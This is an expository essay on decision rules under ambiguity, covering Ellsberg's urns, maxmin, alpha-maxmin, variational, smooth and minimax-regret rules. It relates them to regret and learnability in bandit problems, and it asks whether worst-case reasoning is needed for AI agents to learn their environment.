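# Which attitudes toward ambiguity can an agent hold and still learn its environment?

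## Background: ambiguity, decision rules and what it means to learn

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty that an agent cannot express as a single probability distribution. Under risk, by contrast, the agent knows the probabilities, as in roulette. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing under ambiguity and have compared them mainly by the patterns of preference each one allows. Another test is whether an agent that acts repeatedly in the same environment can learn enough about it, given its attitude toward ambiguity, to come close to the best performance available. This matters for the design of advanced AI agents because some researchers base their theories of such agents on worst-case reasoning. They would have a principled reason to do so if no other sensible attitude toward ambiguity permitted learning.

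### Two urns and a set of probabilities

In the classic illustration of ambiguity, from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) asked people to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls, some red and some black. They can check that the known urn contains exactly 50 of each, but they have no information about the ratio in the unknown urn. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the colour they bet on and nothing otherwise. Most people did not care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the known urn whether the bet was on red or black. A small minority preferred the unknown urn both times.

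No assignment of probabilities fits either pattern. If someone prefers the known urn for a bet on red because red seems more likely there, then red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Black must then have a probability above one half in that urn, so the same person should switch to it when betting on black. Many of Ellsberg's respondents declined to switch even after thinking about the conflict. One of them was Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice imply that people act on definite probabilities.

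Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for the quality of a person's information, which depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. He described his respondents as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates implied, though he did not think they were fatalists. He noticed that a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn made people only a little less reluctant to bet on it, but he expected more draws to narrow the range of reasonable probabilities.

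Later theorists treated that range as the belief itself. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and for an urn with two colours it is an interval. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of the field, uses the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 for the unknown urn and the single value 0.5 for the known one. A $100 bet on either colour then has an expected payoff between $30 and $70 from the unknown urn and exactly $50 from the known one. An agent that values each bet by its lowest expected payoff (the maxmin rule) always chooses the known urn, because $50 is more than $30. An agent that values each bet by its highest expected payoff chooses the unknown urn, because $70 is more than $50, as Ellsberg's minority did. The two agents hold the same belief but differ in their decision rule, the formula that turns an ambiguous prospect into one number.

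Under maxmin, each bet on the unknown urn is worth $30 on its own, yet someone who holds both bets will collect $100 for certain. The two valuations use different distributions, because the worst distribution for red is the best one for black.

Requiring the set to be closed and convex is a mild restriction. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that adding all mixtures of a set's distributions does not change the lowest expected payoff, since a mixture's expected payoff lies between those of its components. The set's width is harder to settle. If it had to match the bare information about the unknown urn, the interval of winning probabilities would run from 0 to 1, and a maxmin agent would rather bet on an urn with one winning ball in a hundred. Hill reports the usual reply that a belief may go beyond the objective information. But under maxmin a wider set also makes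 the agent more cautious, so an observer cannot easily tell from the agent's choices how much of the width reflects belief and how much reflects dislike of uncertainty. Treating the set as belief and the rule as attitude is therefore partly a convention.

### Learning by acting

The simplest model of an agent that learns by acting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In a two-armed bandit, the agent pulls one of two levers in each round, sees an outcome, and receives a reward that depends on that outcome. In the ordinary version, each lever has its own fixed distribution of rewards, which the agent does not know. The agent starts with a class of hypotheses, each of which proposes how outcomes depend on actions.

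Suppose the class contains two hypotheses. Under the first, the left lever pays one unit with probability 0.6 and the right lever with probability 0.4. Under the second, these probabilities are swapped. Regret is the learner's expected shortfall against an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. (Economists also use "minimax regret" as the name of a decision rule, which is a separate concept.) An agent that always pulls the left lever has no regret if the first hypothesis is true. If the second is true, it loses an expected 0.2 units per round, or 2,000 units over 10,000 rounds, and its average regret stays at 0.2 however long it plays.

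An agent does far better if it experiments, for example by pulling each lever 100 times and then staying with the one that paid out more often. It loses 20 units in expectation on the 100 pulls of the worse lever. It also settles on the wrong lever about one time in 500, which adds roughly 4 units to its expected loss over 10,000 rounds. Its regret is then about 24 units under either hypothesis, or 0.0024 a round. Longer runs need a longer trial period, because a fixed chance of choosing the wrong lever would leave a small expected loss in every later round.

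A class of hypotheses is learnable if an agent can settle on a way of acting, before it knows which hypothesis is true, whose average regret shrinks to zero under every hypothesis in the class. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* adapts this definition to agents that discount the future. Regret must vanish as the agent becomes more and more patient, and the agent may use a different policy for each degree of patience. (Infra-Bayesianism is a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel about agents that learn under ambiguity and judge their options by the worst case.) The paper also proves that if a countable class is learnable, an ordinary Bayesian agent that gives every hypothesis in it nonzero prior probability will learn the class just by maximizing its expected performance.

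Average regret per round vanishes only if total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For bandits with a fixed number of levers, the benchmark is growth on the order of √T. The table compares regret of exactly √T with the steady loss of the agent that keeps pulling the wrong lever.

| Rounds | Regret of √T | Average per round | Regret at a steady 0.2 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
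| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 200,000 |

An agent with square-root regret keeps falling further behind the informed agent in total reward, but its average loss per round shrinks by a factor of ten with each hundredfold increase in experience. Kosoy sets out the known bounds. Some algorithms guarantee regret of this order for every bandit with a given number of levers, and no algorithm can guarantee slower growth. Over T rounds, the hard cases are levers whose average rewards differ by about 1/√T. Telling them apart takes on the order of T pulls, and losing 1/√T in each of T rounds adds up to √T. The total is smaller when the gap is wider, because the agent detects it sooner, or when it is narrower, because each pull of the worse lever loses less.

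One standard algorithm, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each lever's average reward so far and pulls the lever with the highest total. This total is an optimistic estimate of the lever's value, and the bonus shrinks as the agent pulls that lever more. If the estimate is right, the agent is already doing well; otherwise it discovers the error and corrects it, which cannot happen too often. This optimism is about which hypothesis is true, and an agent can combine it with pessimism about whatever a hypothesis leaves open.

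### Traps

An agent can learn by trial and error only if it can recover from its errors. The standard counterexample comes from Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* develops it into a pair of environments. In the first, an agent that goes left on its first move enters heaven and suffers no loss from then on, while an agent that goes right enters hell and suffers the maximum loss of 1 in every later round. In the second, the directions are swapped. The agent's later moves make no difference in either environment.

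Suppose the agent goes left with probability p. Its average regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, however patient the agent is. The agent does learn which environment it is in, but too late to use the knowledge. A Bayesian who assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to the two environments does best to go right, but still faces a permanent expected loss of 0.4.

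A trap is an action whose bad consequences the agent cannot undo. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls traps a big open problem for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory, and notes that the real world is full of them, the most important being death. Theorists mostly set traps aside. Ordinary bandits contain none, because every round offers the same actions as the last. The essay proves that any class of such bandits is learnable by an agent that plays whatever has worked best so far and tries the alternatives less and less often. Environments with a changing state need a further condition to be learnable, for instance that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

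Traps therefore limit what a test of decision rules can show. Each environment in the heaven-and-hell pair has definite outcomes, so every attitude toward ambiguity fails there for the same reason. To test whether a particular attitude obstructs learning, we have to start with hypotheses that an agent could learn if it faced no ambiguity.

### What data can settle and what they may not

In the bandit with two hypotheses, the agent was uncertain only about which hypothesis was true. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, use another pair of urn problems to separate this uncertainty from uncertainty that may remain however much data the agent sees. An urn holds five balls. A coin toss decides whether one of them, the "coin ball", is black or white. The agent knows only that the other four include at least one of each colour. In one version of the problem, the agent draws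 from this same urn forever and puts the ball back each time. In the other version, the coin ball keeps its colour, but before every draw a new administrator, who knows nothing of the past, replaces the other four balls with any four that include at least one of each colour.

The two problems look identical before the first draw. With the fixed urn, the share of black draws settles down and the agent can eventually treat it as a known probability, so the ambiguity goes away. With the changing urns, ambiguity may remain. An agent that knew the coin ball was black could still say only that the chance of black on the next draw is between 0.4 and 0.8, because the next administrator may put in anything from one to three black balls. If the coin ball is white, the interval is 0.2 to 0.6. Epstein and Schneider show that, under regularity conditions, the agent's beliefs come to concentrate on one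 value of the fixed feature while ambiguity about the changing ones persists. The conditions matter because a long-run share of one half would fit a coin ball of either colour.

A precise hypothesis gives one distribution of outcomes for each action, as in the bandit with two levers. An imprecise hypothesis gives a credal set for each action. Theorists call whatever determines the outcomes within that set "nature", and its choices may depend on the agent's earlier actions. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe this process as a game. At the start, nature fixes the true hypothesis and hides it from the agent. In each round, the agent picks an action, nature picks a distribution from the credal set for that action, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives its reward.

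In Kosoy's example, a city chooses its traffic light settings each day. The expected traffic on one road and the expected total number of leisure trips from a residential district are unknown constants. How those trips divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves. A hypothesis consists of values for the two constants, which the city can hope to learn. It leaves the division of trips open, and last month's figures may not help predict tomorrow's.

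Kosoy and Pathak doubt that a large enough class of precise hypotheses can replace imprecise ones when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner, because the learner then cannot hold a full description of its surroundings. They regard this as a likely condition for advanced AI. Good performance within a class also guarantees nothing outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that takes a bad action until its observations stop strictly alternating, and takes the good one from then on. A long alternation is very improbable under every bandit hypothesis, so this behavior adds almost nothing to the agent's regret within the class. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the bad action forever.

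When hypotheses are precise, an agent's attitude toward ambiguity stops mattering once it knows which hypothesis is true, but when they are imprecise, it still needs a decision rule to value its options. The question is which rules allow such an agent to learn. To answer it, we first choose a rule and specify what it computes, then ask whether data can remove the ambiguity. If so, the rule matters mainly for whether the agent bothers to collect the data. Where the ambiguity remains, we must also specify how the agent updates and revises its plans, and find a fair target, since no learner can be expected to foresee nature's choices. Only then can we test the rule for learnability and judge how much the result supports worst-case reasoning in AI agents.

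## Choosing a decision rule: what each one computes

The choice of decision rule matters only when no single option is best under every distribution in the credal set. Suppose a safe option pays 0.5, and a risky option pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent knows that the chance of success is either 0.2 or 0.9, and nothing else about it. Payoffs are in units of utility, so they already reflect the agent's attitude toward ordinary risk. If the chance is 0.2, the safe option is better by 0.3. If it is 0.9, the risky option is better by 0.4.

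The survey *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) describes a rule proposed by the economist Truman Bewley, which ranks one option above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. Bewley's rule gives no ranking in this example. The other rules agree with it wherever it ranks two options, and differ in how they rank the pairs it leaves unranked.

An expected-utility agent uses a single distribution P, so it can compare any two options by their expected payoffs, where E(f, P) is the expected payoff of option f under P. If the agent gives the two cases even odds, the risky option's overall chance of success is 0.55, so the agent takes it. The usual axioms behind this rule require a complete and transitive ranking, a preference for options that do better in every state of the world, a form of continuity, and independence. Independence means that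 if the agent prefers f to g, it must also prefer a half-and-half lottery between f and h to one between g and h, for any third option h.

The two bets on Ellsberg's unknown urn show why an agent facing ambiguity might reject independence. Suppose the agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and is offered a contract under which a fair coin, tossed after the draw, decides which colour wins. This contract is a mixture of the two bets, and it removes the ambiguity because it wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. Mixing the bet on red with itself just gives the bet on red, which is still ambiguous. Independence requires the agent to be indifferent between these two mixtures, but an agent that dislikes ambiguity will prefer the contract. Most of the rules below keep the other axioms and weaken independence.

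### Maxmin

A maxmin agent with credal set C values an option at its lowest expected payoff:

V(f) = min { E(f, P) : P in C }

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) axiomatized the rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They replaced independence with certainty-independence, which applies only when the third option h is equally good in every state and so cannot serve as a hedge. They also added uncertainty aversion, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to find any mixture of them at least as good as either. An agent satisfies these two conditions and the remaining axioms exactly when it acts as if it maximized its lowest expected payoff over some closed, convex set of priors, which its choices determine uniquely.

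The risky option is worth 0.2 under maxmin, so the agent takes the safe one. It would do the same if the favourable case guaranteed success, because maxmin uses only the unfavourable case. Adding a distribution to the set can lower an option's value but never raise it.

Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge that maxmin looks almost paranoid, as if nature chose the distribution to hurt the agent. They give the usual reply that the agent's set of distributions may be narrower than its information allows. Someone who knows only that the chance lies between 0.2 and 0.9 might act on the range from 0.55 to 0.8, and would then take the risky option. This makes maxmin less extreme as a description of people, but it is less help to someone designing an agent, who still has to decide how far to shrink the set.

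Maxmin has three advantages. It needs no information beyond the set, it ranks every pair of options, and its ranking stays the same if we multiply all payoffs by the same positive number or add the same amount to each.

### Alpha-maxmin

A less pessimistic agent can take the best case into account as well:

V(f) = α · min { E(f, P) : P in C } + (1 − α) · max { E(f, P) : P in C }

The risky option is then worth 0.2α + 0.9(1 − α), or 0.9 − 0.7α. This exceeds 0.5 when α is below 4/7, so an agent can put slightly more weight on the worst case than on the best and still take the risk.

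The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the idea in 1951 for an agent that has no probabilities and averages the worst and best outcomes directly. (He stated the weight on the best case first, so his coefficient runs the other way.) The essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* reconstructs his argument for ignoring everything in between. Suppose there are three states, and compare an option that pays (0, 0, 1) across them with one that pays (1, 1, 0). Neither option distinguishes the first two states, so merging those states should not affect the comparison. After the merger, the options pay (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ only in how we label the states, so the agent should be indifferent. Relabelling the original three states turns (1, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1). The agent must therefore be indifferent between (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and any option that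 pays (0, x, 1) with x between 0 and 1.

But (0, 1, 1) is never worse than (0, 0, 1) and is better in one state. According to the essay, Hurwicz's axioms become inconsistent if we also require an agent to prefer such an option. The problem is milder when the agent has a credal set. If every distribution in the set gives the middle state positive probability, an improvement there raises both the lowest and the highest expected payoff.

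Hill reports that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when it may hold ten colours instead of two, a pattern that alpha-maxmin can accommodate and maxmin cannot. Suppose an agent with α = 3/4 considers every composition of the unknown urn possible. The chance of winning a bet on one colour from that urn can then be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent values the bet at 0.25. With two colours, the agent prefers the known urn, which offers a chance of 0.5. With ten colours, the known urn offers only 0.1, so the agent prefers the unknown one. A maxmin agent with the same set would value the bet on the unknown urn at zero in both problems and choose the known urn each time.

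The axioms for alpha-maxmin are less tidy. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) kept certainty-independence but dropped uncertainty aversion. Gilboa and Marinacci explain that the resulting formula is still a weighted average of a lowest and a highest expected payoff, but the weight α can vary from one option to another. A constant α requires a further axiom, which allows only α = 0 or α = 1 when there are finitely many states.

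This result bears on a dispute about what α measures. On the usual reading, which *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025) follows, the set represents the ambiguity the agent perceives, and α represents the agent's aversion to it. An observer who sees only choices often cannot separate the two. Suppose an agent has α = 3/4 and a range of 0.2 to 0.9 for the chance of success. It bets on success as if that chance were 0.375, and on failure as if it were 0.725. A pure maxmin agent with a range of 0.375 to 0.725 values every bet on success or failure the same way. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with three states, in which α = 3/4 with a wide set and α = 1 with a narrower one produce identical preferences.

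The two rules sometimes differ. Suppose an urn contains red, black and yellow balls in unknown proportions, and an agent with α = 3/4 considers every composition possible. The agent values a one-unit bet on red at 0.25, and the same bet on black at 0.25. An even mixture of the two bets has an expected payoff between 0 and 0.5, so the agent values it at 0.125, less than either bet alone. A maxmin agent never values a mixture of two equally valued bets below the bets themselves. In *The von Neumann/Morgenstern Approach to Ambiguity*, Dumav and Stinchcombe (2013) find a broad class of symmetric problems in which any α above 1/2 makes an agent averse to ambiguity. Once the problems include triangular sets of distributions over payoffs, only α = 1 makes the agent ambiguity averse.

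Dembo and colleagues analyze an experiment in which 154 subjects each made 50 choices of how to divide a budget among three assets. One asset paid out with a known chance of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. The researchers assumed the set contained every possible division of those two thirds and estimated the α that best fitted each subject's choices. The values clustered just above 1/2, which suggests mild aversion to ambiguity, but a maxmin agent with a narrow set around the even division would make the same choices. The α rule fitted better than a single probability distribution for only 42.9 percent of subjects and worse for 44.8 percent.

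I would therefore interpret α as the agent's attitude toward ambiguity only when something other than the agent's choices determines the credal set. For a designed agent, an imprecise hypothesis does this by specifying a credal set for each action. The designer can then choose α separately, even if an outside observer could not infer its value.

### Variational and multiplier preferences

Maxmin treats every distribution as either fully admitted or excluded. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences*, allow degrees in between. Their rule takes the minimum over all distributions but adds a penalty c(P), which is larger for less plausible ones:

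V(f) = min { E(f, P) + c(P) : all P }

The penalty is a convex function whose lowest value is zero, so a sure payoff of 0.5 is still worth 0.5. Setting the penalty to zero inside a credal set and to infinity outside it gives maxmin. If the penalty is infinite for all but one distribution, the rule becomes expected utility. In the example, suppose the penalty is zero for the favourable case, k for the unfavourable case, and rises linearly between them. The risky option is then worth the lower of 0.2 + k and 0.9, so the agent takes it if k is more than 0.3.

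The axioms keep uncertainty aversion but weaken certainty-independence. When two options are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure payoff, changing that payoff cannot alter how a variational agent ranks the mixtures, but changing the proportion can. Gilboa and Marinacci defend this by arguing that two options mixed almost entirely with a sure payoff involve little ambiguity, so an agent may reasonably be less cautious in choosing between them. The drawback is that the ranking can now depend on the scale of the payoffs.

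Multiplier preferences, which the macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced, are the best-known special case. The agent has a best guess Q but does not fully trust it. Its penalty is θ · R(P‖Q), where R is relative entropy, a measure of how far P departs from Q:

R(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) · ln( P(s) / Q(s) ), summed over the states s

A larger θ means more trust in the guess, and an infinite θ gives expected utility. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* presents the motive as a trade-off. An agent that considers only its best guess may overlook serious dangers, while one that considers only bad outcomes may adopt extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions.

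Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows that multiplier preferences are the variational preferences that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, provided at least three separate events matter to the agent. Under this principle, when two options give the same result in some event, their ranking must not depend on what that result is. A multiplier agent can satisfy the principle and still prefer Ellsberg's known urn, because it treats given probabilities differently from its own guesses. When all its options depend only on its own guesses, its choices look like those of an expected-utility agent that is more averse to risk, so an observer needs to see bets of both kinds, with given and with guessed probabilities, to tell the two apart.

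The main weakness of the variational family is its breadth. The axioms place only loose conditions on the penalty c, so much of the agent's behavior depends on which penalty is chosen. Hill adds that the penalty, like the set of priors in maxmin, mixes the agent's beliefs with its attitude toward ambiguity.

### The smooth rule

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give the agent a second-order belief μ, which assigns a probability to each distribution it considers possible. The agent calculates an option's expected payoff under each distribution, applies an increasing function φ to the results, and averages them:

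V(f) = Σ μ(P) · φ( E(f, P) )

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility, because averaging expected payoffs gives the expected payoff under the averaged distribution. If φ is curved, the two stages can't be combined this way. A concave φ makes the agent averse to ambiguity, because a fall in expected payoff lowers its evaluation more than an equal rise increases it. Gilboa and Marinacci place the rule with a concave φ in a wide class whose axioms retain uncertainty aversion but require independence only for lotteries with known probabilities.

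A common choice is φ(x) = −exp(−λx), where λ measures the curvature. To express the result in units of payoff, we find the sure amount that the agent considers equally good:

−(1/λ) · ln( Σ μ(P) · exp(−λ · E(f, P)) )

With even second-order odds and λ = 20, the two cases contribute exp(−4), about 0.018, and exp(−18), which is practically zero. Their average is about 0.0092, which makes the risky option worth about 0.235, so the agent takes the safe option. With λ = 0.5, the risky option is worth about 0.52 and the agent takes it. The agent switches from the risky option to the safe one when λ rises past about 0.83. The risky option's value falls toward the maxmin value of 0.2 as λ grows, and rises toward 0.55 as λ approaches zero.

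Klibanoff and colleagues find the rule appealing because it separates the ambiguity in the agent's beliefs, represented by μ, from the agent's attitude toward that ambiguity, represented by φ. Hill agrees that the separation is cleaner than under maxmin, but reports the objection that how much evidence supports a belief is a matter of belief, while the rule lets it affect choice only through φ, which represents taste.

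Recovering the two parts from choices also takes extra assumptions. Dembo and colleagues note that in a standard version of the rule, the ambiguity parameter and the scale of utility enter only as a product. In *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, Ozbek (2026) studies a more general model in which perceived ambiguity and attitude can both vary with the agent's level of utility. He identifies the perceived ambiguity at each level, but finds that without further restrictions linking the levels, an apparent change in attitude between them may not correspond to any difference in behavior.

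### Why multiplier and exponential smooth preferences agree

The multiplier rule describes a contest with nature and the smooth rule describes an average, but the two can give identical values. Suppose the multiplier agent's states are the two cases in the example, with expected payoffs of 0.2 and 0.9, and its best guess is that they are equally likely. Nature can shift the odds toward the unfavourable case, but doing so incurs a penalty.

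Write x for the expected payoff in a case, μ for the best-guess odds and ν for the odds that nature chooses. For a given θ, let Z be the sum of μ · exp(−x/θ) over the cases, and let ν* be the odds μ · exp(−x/θ) / Z. Substituting the definition of ν* into the formula for relative entropy gives

Σ ν · x + θ · R(ν‖μ) = −θ · ln Z + θ · R(ν‖ν*)

Only the last term depends on ν. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero when its two arguments are equal, so the minimum is at ν = ν* and equals −θ · ln Z. This is the exponential smooth value with λ = 1/θ.

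When θ is 0.05, nature puts all but about a millionth of the probability on the unfavourable case. The expected payoff falls to 0.2, the penalty adds about 0.035, and the total is 0.235. When θ is 2, nature raises the probability of the unfavourable case only from 0.5 to 0.587. The expected payoff is then 0.49, the penalty adds 0.03, and the total is 0.52.

Strzalecki uses the general form of this identity to show that relative entropy is the only variational penalty that yields an averaging rule, and that the exponential (with the straight line as its limit) is the only curve that yields a variational rule. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) represents a broad class of rules, including alpha-maxmin, as a game between two selves.

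The match depends on what nature may alter. Suppose the multiplier agent instead takes success and failure as its states, with a best-guess chance of success of 0.55. Nature can now push the chance of success below 0.2 by incurring the penalty. The risky option is worth about 0.04 when θ is 0.05 and about 0.49 when θ is 2, so the agent declines it in both cases. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* similarly distinguishes ambiguity about how to weight several models from the possibility that the models themselves give wrong probabilities.

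Both rules also depend on the scale of the payoffs. At full stakes, an agent with θ = 0.05 turns down the risky option. If we divide every payoff by 100, it values the risky option at about 0.0054 and the safe one at 0.005, so it accepts the risky one. A designer therefore cannot choose θ or λ without also deciding what counts as one unit of payoff. Some people will still find it sensible to worry less about ambiguity when little is at stake.

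### Minimax regret

Savage proposed a rule that compares options with each other instead of valuing each one separately. For each distribution, the agent calculates how far each option falls short of the best option under that distribution. It then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The risky option falls short of the safe one by 0.3 if the chance of success is 0.2, and the safe option falls short of the risky one by 0.4 if the chance is 0.9. The agent takes the risky option because the largest shortfall there is smaller. It considers the same cases as the maxmin agent and also looks for the worst, but it chooses differently because it counts a missed opportunity as a loss.

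Minimax regret's ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose a third option pays 1 for certain in the unfavourable case and nothing in the favourable one. In the unfavourable case, the safe option then falls short of the best available payoff by 0.5 and the risky option by 0.8. The new option falls short by 0.9 in the favourable case. Adding it makes the agent switch to the safe option, even though the agent does not choose the new one. All the other rules give each option a value that does not depend on what else is available.

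### The information each rule requires

Gilboa and Marinacci describe a 70-year-old smoker, John, who consults five online calculators about his chance of developing heart disease within ten years. The calculators give 25, 27, 25, 53 and 50 percent. If John treats these as his possible distributions, maxmin and alpha-maxmin need only the lowest and highest figures to evaluate any bet on the disease. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts alpha-maxmin because it works directly from a set, without a prior or a penalty. A variational agent must also decide how implausible each figure is, and a smooth agent must give each one a probability. Minimax regret requires the set and a full list of the available options.

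| Rule | What it requires besides payoffs | Risky option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | one distribution (here even odds on the cases) | 0.55 | risky |
| Maxmin | a set | 0.2 | safe |
| Alpha-maxmin | a set and α | 0.9 − 0.7α | risky if α < 4/7 |
| Multiplier, θ = 0.05, or smooth, λ = 20 | odds on the cases and θ or λ | 0.235 | safe |
| Multiplier, θ = 2, or smooth, λ = 0.5 | odds on the cases and θ or λ | 0.52 | risky |
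| Minimax regret | a set and the available options | largest shortfall 0.3, against 0.4 for safe | risky |

Gilboa and Marinacci consider the second-order belief a drawback of the smooth rule, since an agent that cannot settle on one distribution may find it no easier to assign probabilities to all of them. But choosing a set of distributions also takes judgment. A sixth calculator with an extreme figure would change John's maxmin values however little he trusted it, unless he left it out altogether, while a smooth agent could include it with a small weight.

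The curvature, λ, determines how much the second-order belief affects an option's value. Suppose evidence lowers the probability of the unfavourable case from one half to one tenth. The value of the risky option rises from 0.52 to about 0.82 when λ = 0.5, but only from 0.235 to about 0.315 when λ = 20, where the agent still takes the safe option.

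## When data can remove the ambiguity: does the agent bother to learn?

Suppose an agent is unsure only which of several precise environments it is in, and commits to a plan before it starts. The agent can still respond to data, because a plan can include instructions such as "pull each lever 100 times, then stay with the one that paid out more often". Each plan has a definite expected payoff per round in each environment, so choosing a plan is like choosing a bet, with environments in place of the colours in an urn. Any rule for valuing bets can therefore be used to value plans.

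In this setting no attitude toward ambiguity rules out learning, because a plan that learns well is always close to the best plan by the agent's own standard. Some agents will still prefer a plan that never learns. The proof of the first point and the trial example for the second do not come from published sources, but each takes only a few lines of algebra.

### A plan that does well everywhere

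Write u(M, w) for the expected payoff per round of plan M in environment w, and V(w) for the best payoff that any plan could achieve there. Suppose one plan, L, comes within ε of the best in every environment. Then for any other plan M and every w,

u(M, w) ≤ V(w) ≤ u(L, w) + ε

If we added ε to L's payoff in every environment, L would be at least as good as M everywhere. Maxmin, alpha-maxmin and variational preferences are all monotone, meaning that an option that does at least as well in every environment never gets a lower value. Under all three, adding ε to every payoff raises an option's value by exactly ε, so M's value is at most ε above L's. Since this holds for every M, L is within ε of the best plan under each of these rules.

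The exponential smooth rule has the same two properties, so the same bound applies. Other smooth rules are also monotone, but under them, adding a constant to every payoff can change a plan's value by a different amount. If φ is continuous over the whole range of payoffs, a small ε still makes only a small difference. For example, with φ(x) = √x, the average of φ for any other plan exceeds L's by at most √ε. Under minimax regret, L is within ε of the best plan, because its largest shortfall is at most ε and no plan's can be below zero.

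In the earlier bandit with two levers, an agent with any of these attitudes (if smooth, with an exponential curve) gives up at most about 0.0024 per round, by its own valuation, if it adopts the plan of trying each lever 100 times. This loss shrinks to zero as the horizon grows and the plan improves.

The argument assumes that L exists, but traps can prevent that. It also assumes that the agent keeps to its plan and that each environment is precise enough to give every plan a single expected payoff.

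### A trial that some agents decline

The converse is false, because a plan can be the best available by the agent's own standard and still have large regret in an environment that gets no weight under that standard.

We can treat the earlier safe and risky options as the two arms of a bandit. The safe arm pays 0.5, and the risky arm averages 0.2 in the bad environment and 0.9 in the good one. The agent can learn which environment it is in by pulling the risky arm for a share x of the horizon, then use the better arm for the rest. This plan averages 0.9 in the good environment and 0.5 − 0.3x in the bad one, where it earns 0.2 during the trial and 0.5 afterwards. Pulling the risky arm for the whole horizon earns the same in the good environment and less in the bad one, so the only serious alternative is to stay with the safe arm and earn 0.5 in both.

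A maxmin agent whose credal set contains every belief about the environment values the trial at 0.5 − 0.3x. This is below 0.5 for any x above zero, so the agent never runs the trial, no matter how short the trial is or how long the horizon is. If the environment is good, the agent loses 0.4 a round forever.

If the same agent instead holds that the chance of the good environment is between 0.1 and 0.9, the lowest expected payoff comes from a chance of 0.1:

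0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · (0.5 − 0.3x) = 0.54 − 0.27x

This exceeds 0.5 when x is below 0.04/0.27, or about 0.148. An alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.9 that considers every belief possible does the same calculation, with a weight of 0.9 on the worst case and 0.1 on the best case.

For the exponential smooth rule with λ = 20 and even odds, the trial is better than the safe arm when

½ · exp(−20 · (0.5 − 0.3x)) + ½ · exp(−18) < exp(−10)

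Multiplying both sides by 2 · exp(10) gives exp(6x) < 2 − exp(−8), so x must be below about 0.115. A minimax-regret agent runs the trial however long it is, because the trial's largest shortfall, 0.3x, is always less than the safe arm's, 0.4.

| Rule and belief | Value of the trial plan | Runs the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, even odds | 0.7 − 0.15x | always |
| Maxmin, every belief | 0.5 − 0.3x | never |
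| Maxmin, chance of good from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.54 − 0.27x | if x < 0.148 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.9, every belief | 0.54 − 0.27x | if x < 0.148 |
| Exponential smooth, λ = 20, even odds | about 0.535 − 0.3x | if x < 0.115 |
| Minimax regret | largest shortfall 0.3x, against 0.4 for safe | always |

These thresholds are easy to meet when the horizon is long. Suppose each pull of the second arm pays 1 or 0, and the agent pulls it ten times and keeps it if at least six pulls pay 1. This rule picks the wrong arm about 0.6 percent of the time in the bad environment and 0.2 percent in the good one. Allowing for these errors, the maxmin agent with the narrower set prefers this trial once the horizon exceeds about 70 rounds, and the smooth agent prefers it once the horizon exceeds about 90.

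The two maxmin agents differ because one of them gives the good environment a probability of at least 0.1 under every distribution in its set. More generally, suppose every distribution in a maxmin agent's set gives each environment a probability of at least δ, and some plan earns within ε of the best possible payoff in every environment. Let P be the distribution in the set under which an informed agent would expect to earn the least. By the earlier bound, the maxmin agent's optimal plan guarantees an expected payoff within ε of that amount. Its expected regret under P is therefore at most ε, and its regret in any one environment is at most ε/δ, since P gives that environment a probability of at least δ. If δ stays fixed as the agent becomes more patient and ε shrinks, the agent learns by following its preferences. An expected-utility agent is the special case with one distribution in the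 set. When the set includes a distribution that makes the bad environment certain, δ is zero and the bound doesn't limit regret.

Variational agents run the trial under even weaker conditions. With the earlier linear penalty, which reaches k in the bad environment, the agent runs the trial if x is below k/0.3, so any positive k is sufficient if the trial is short enough.

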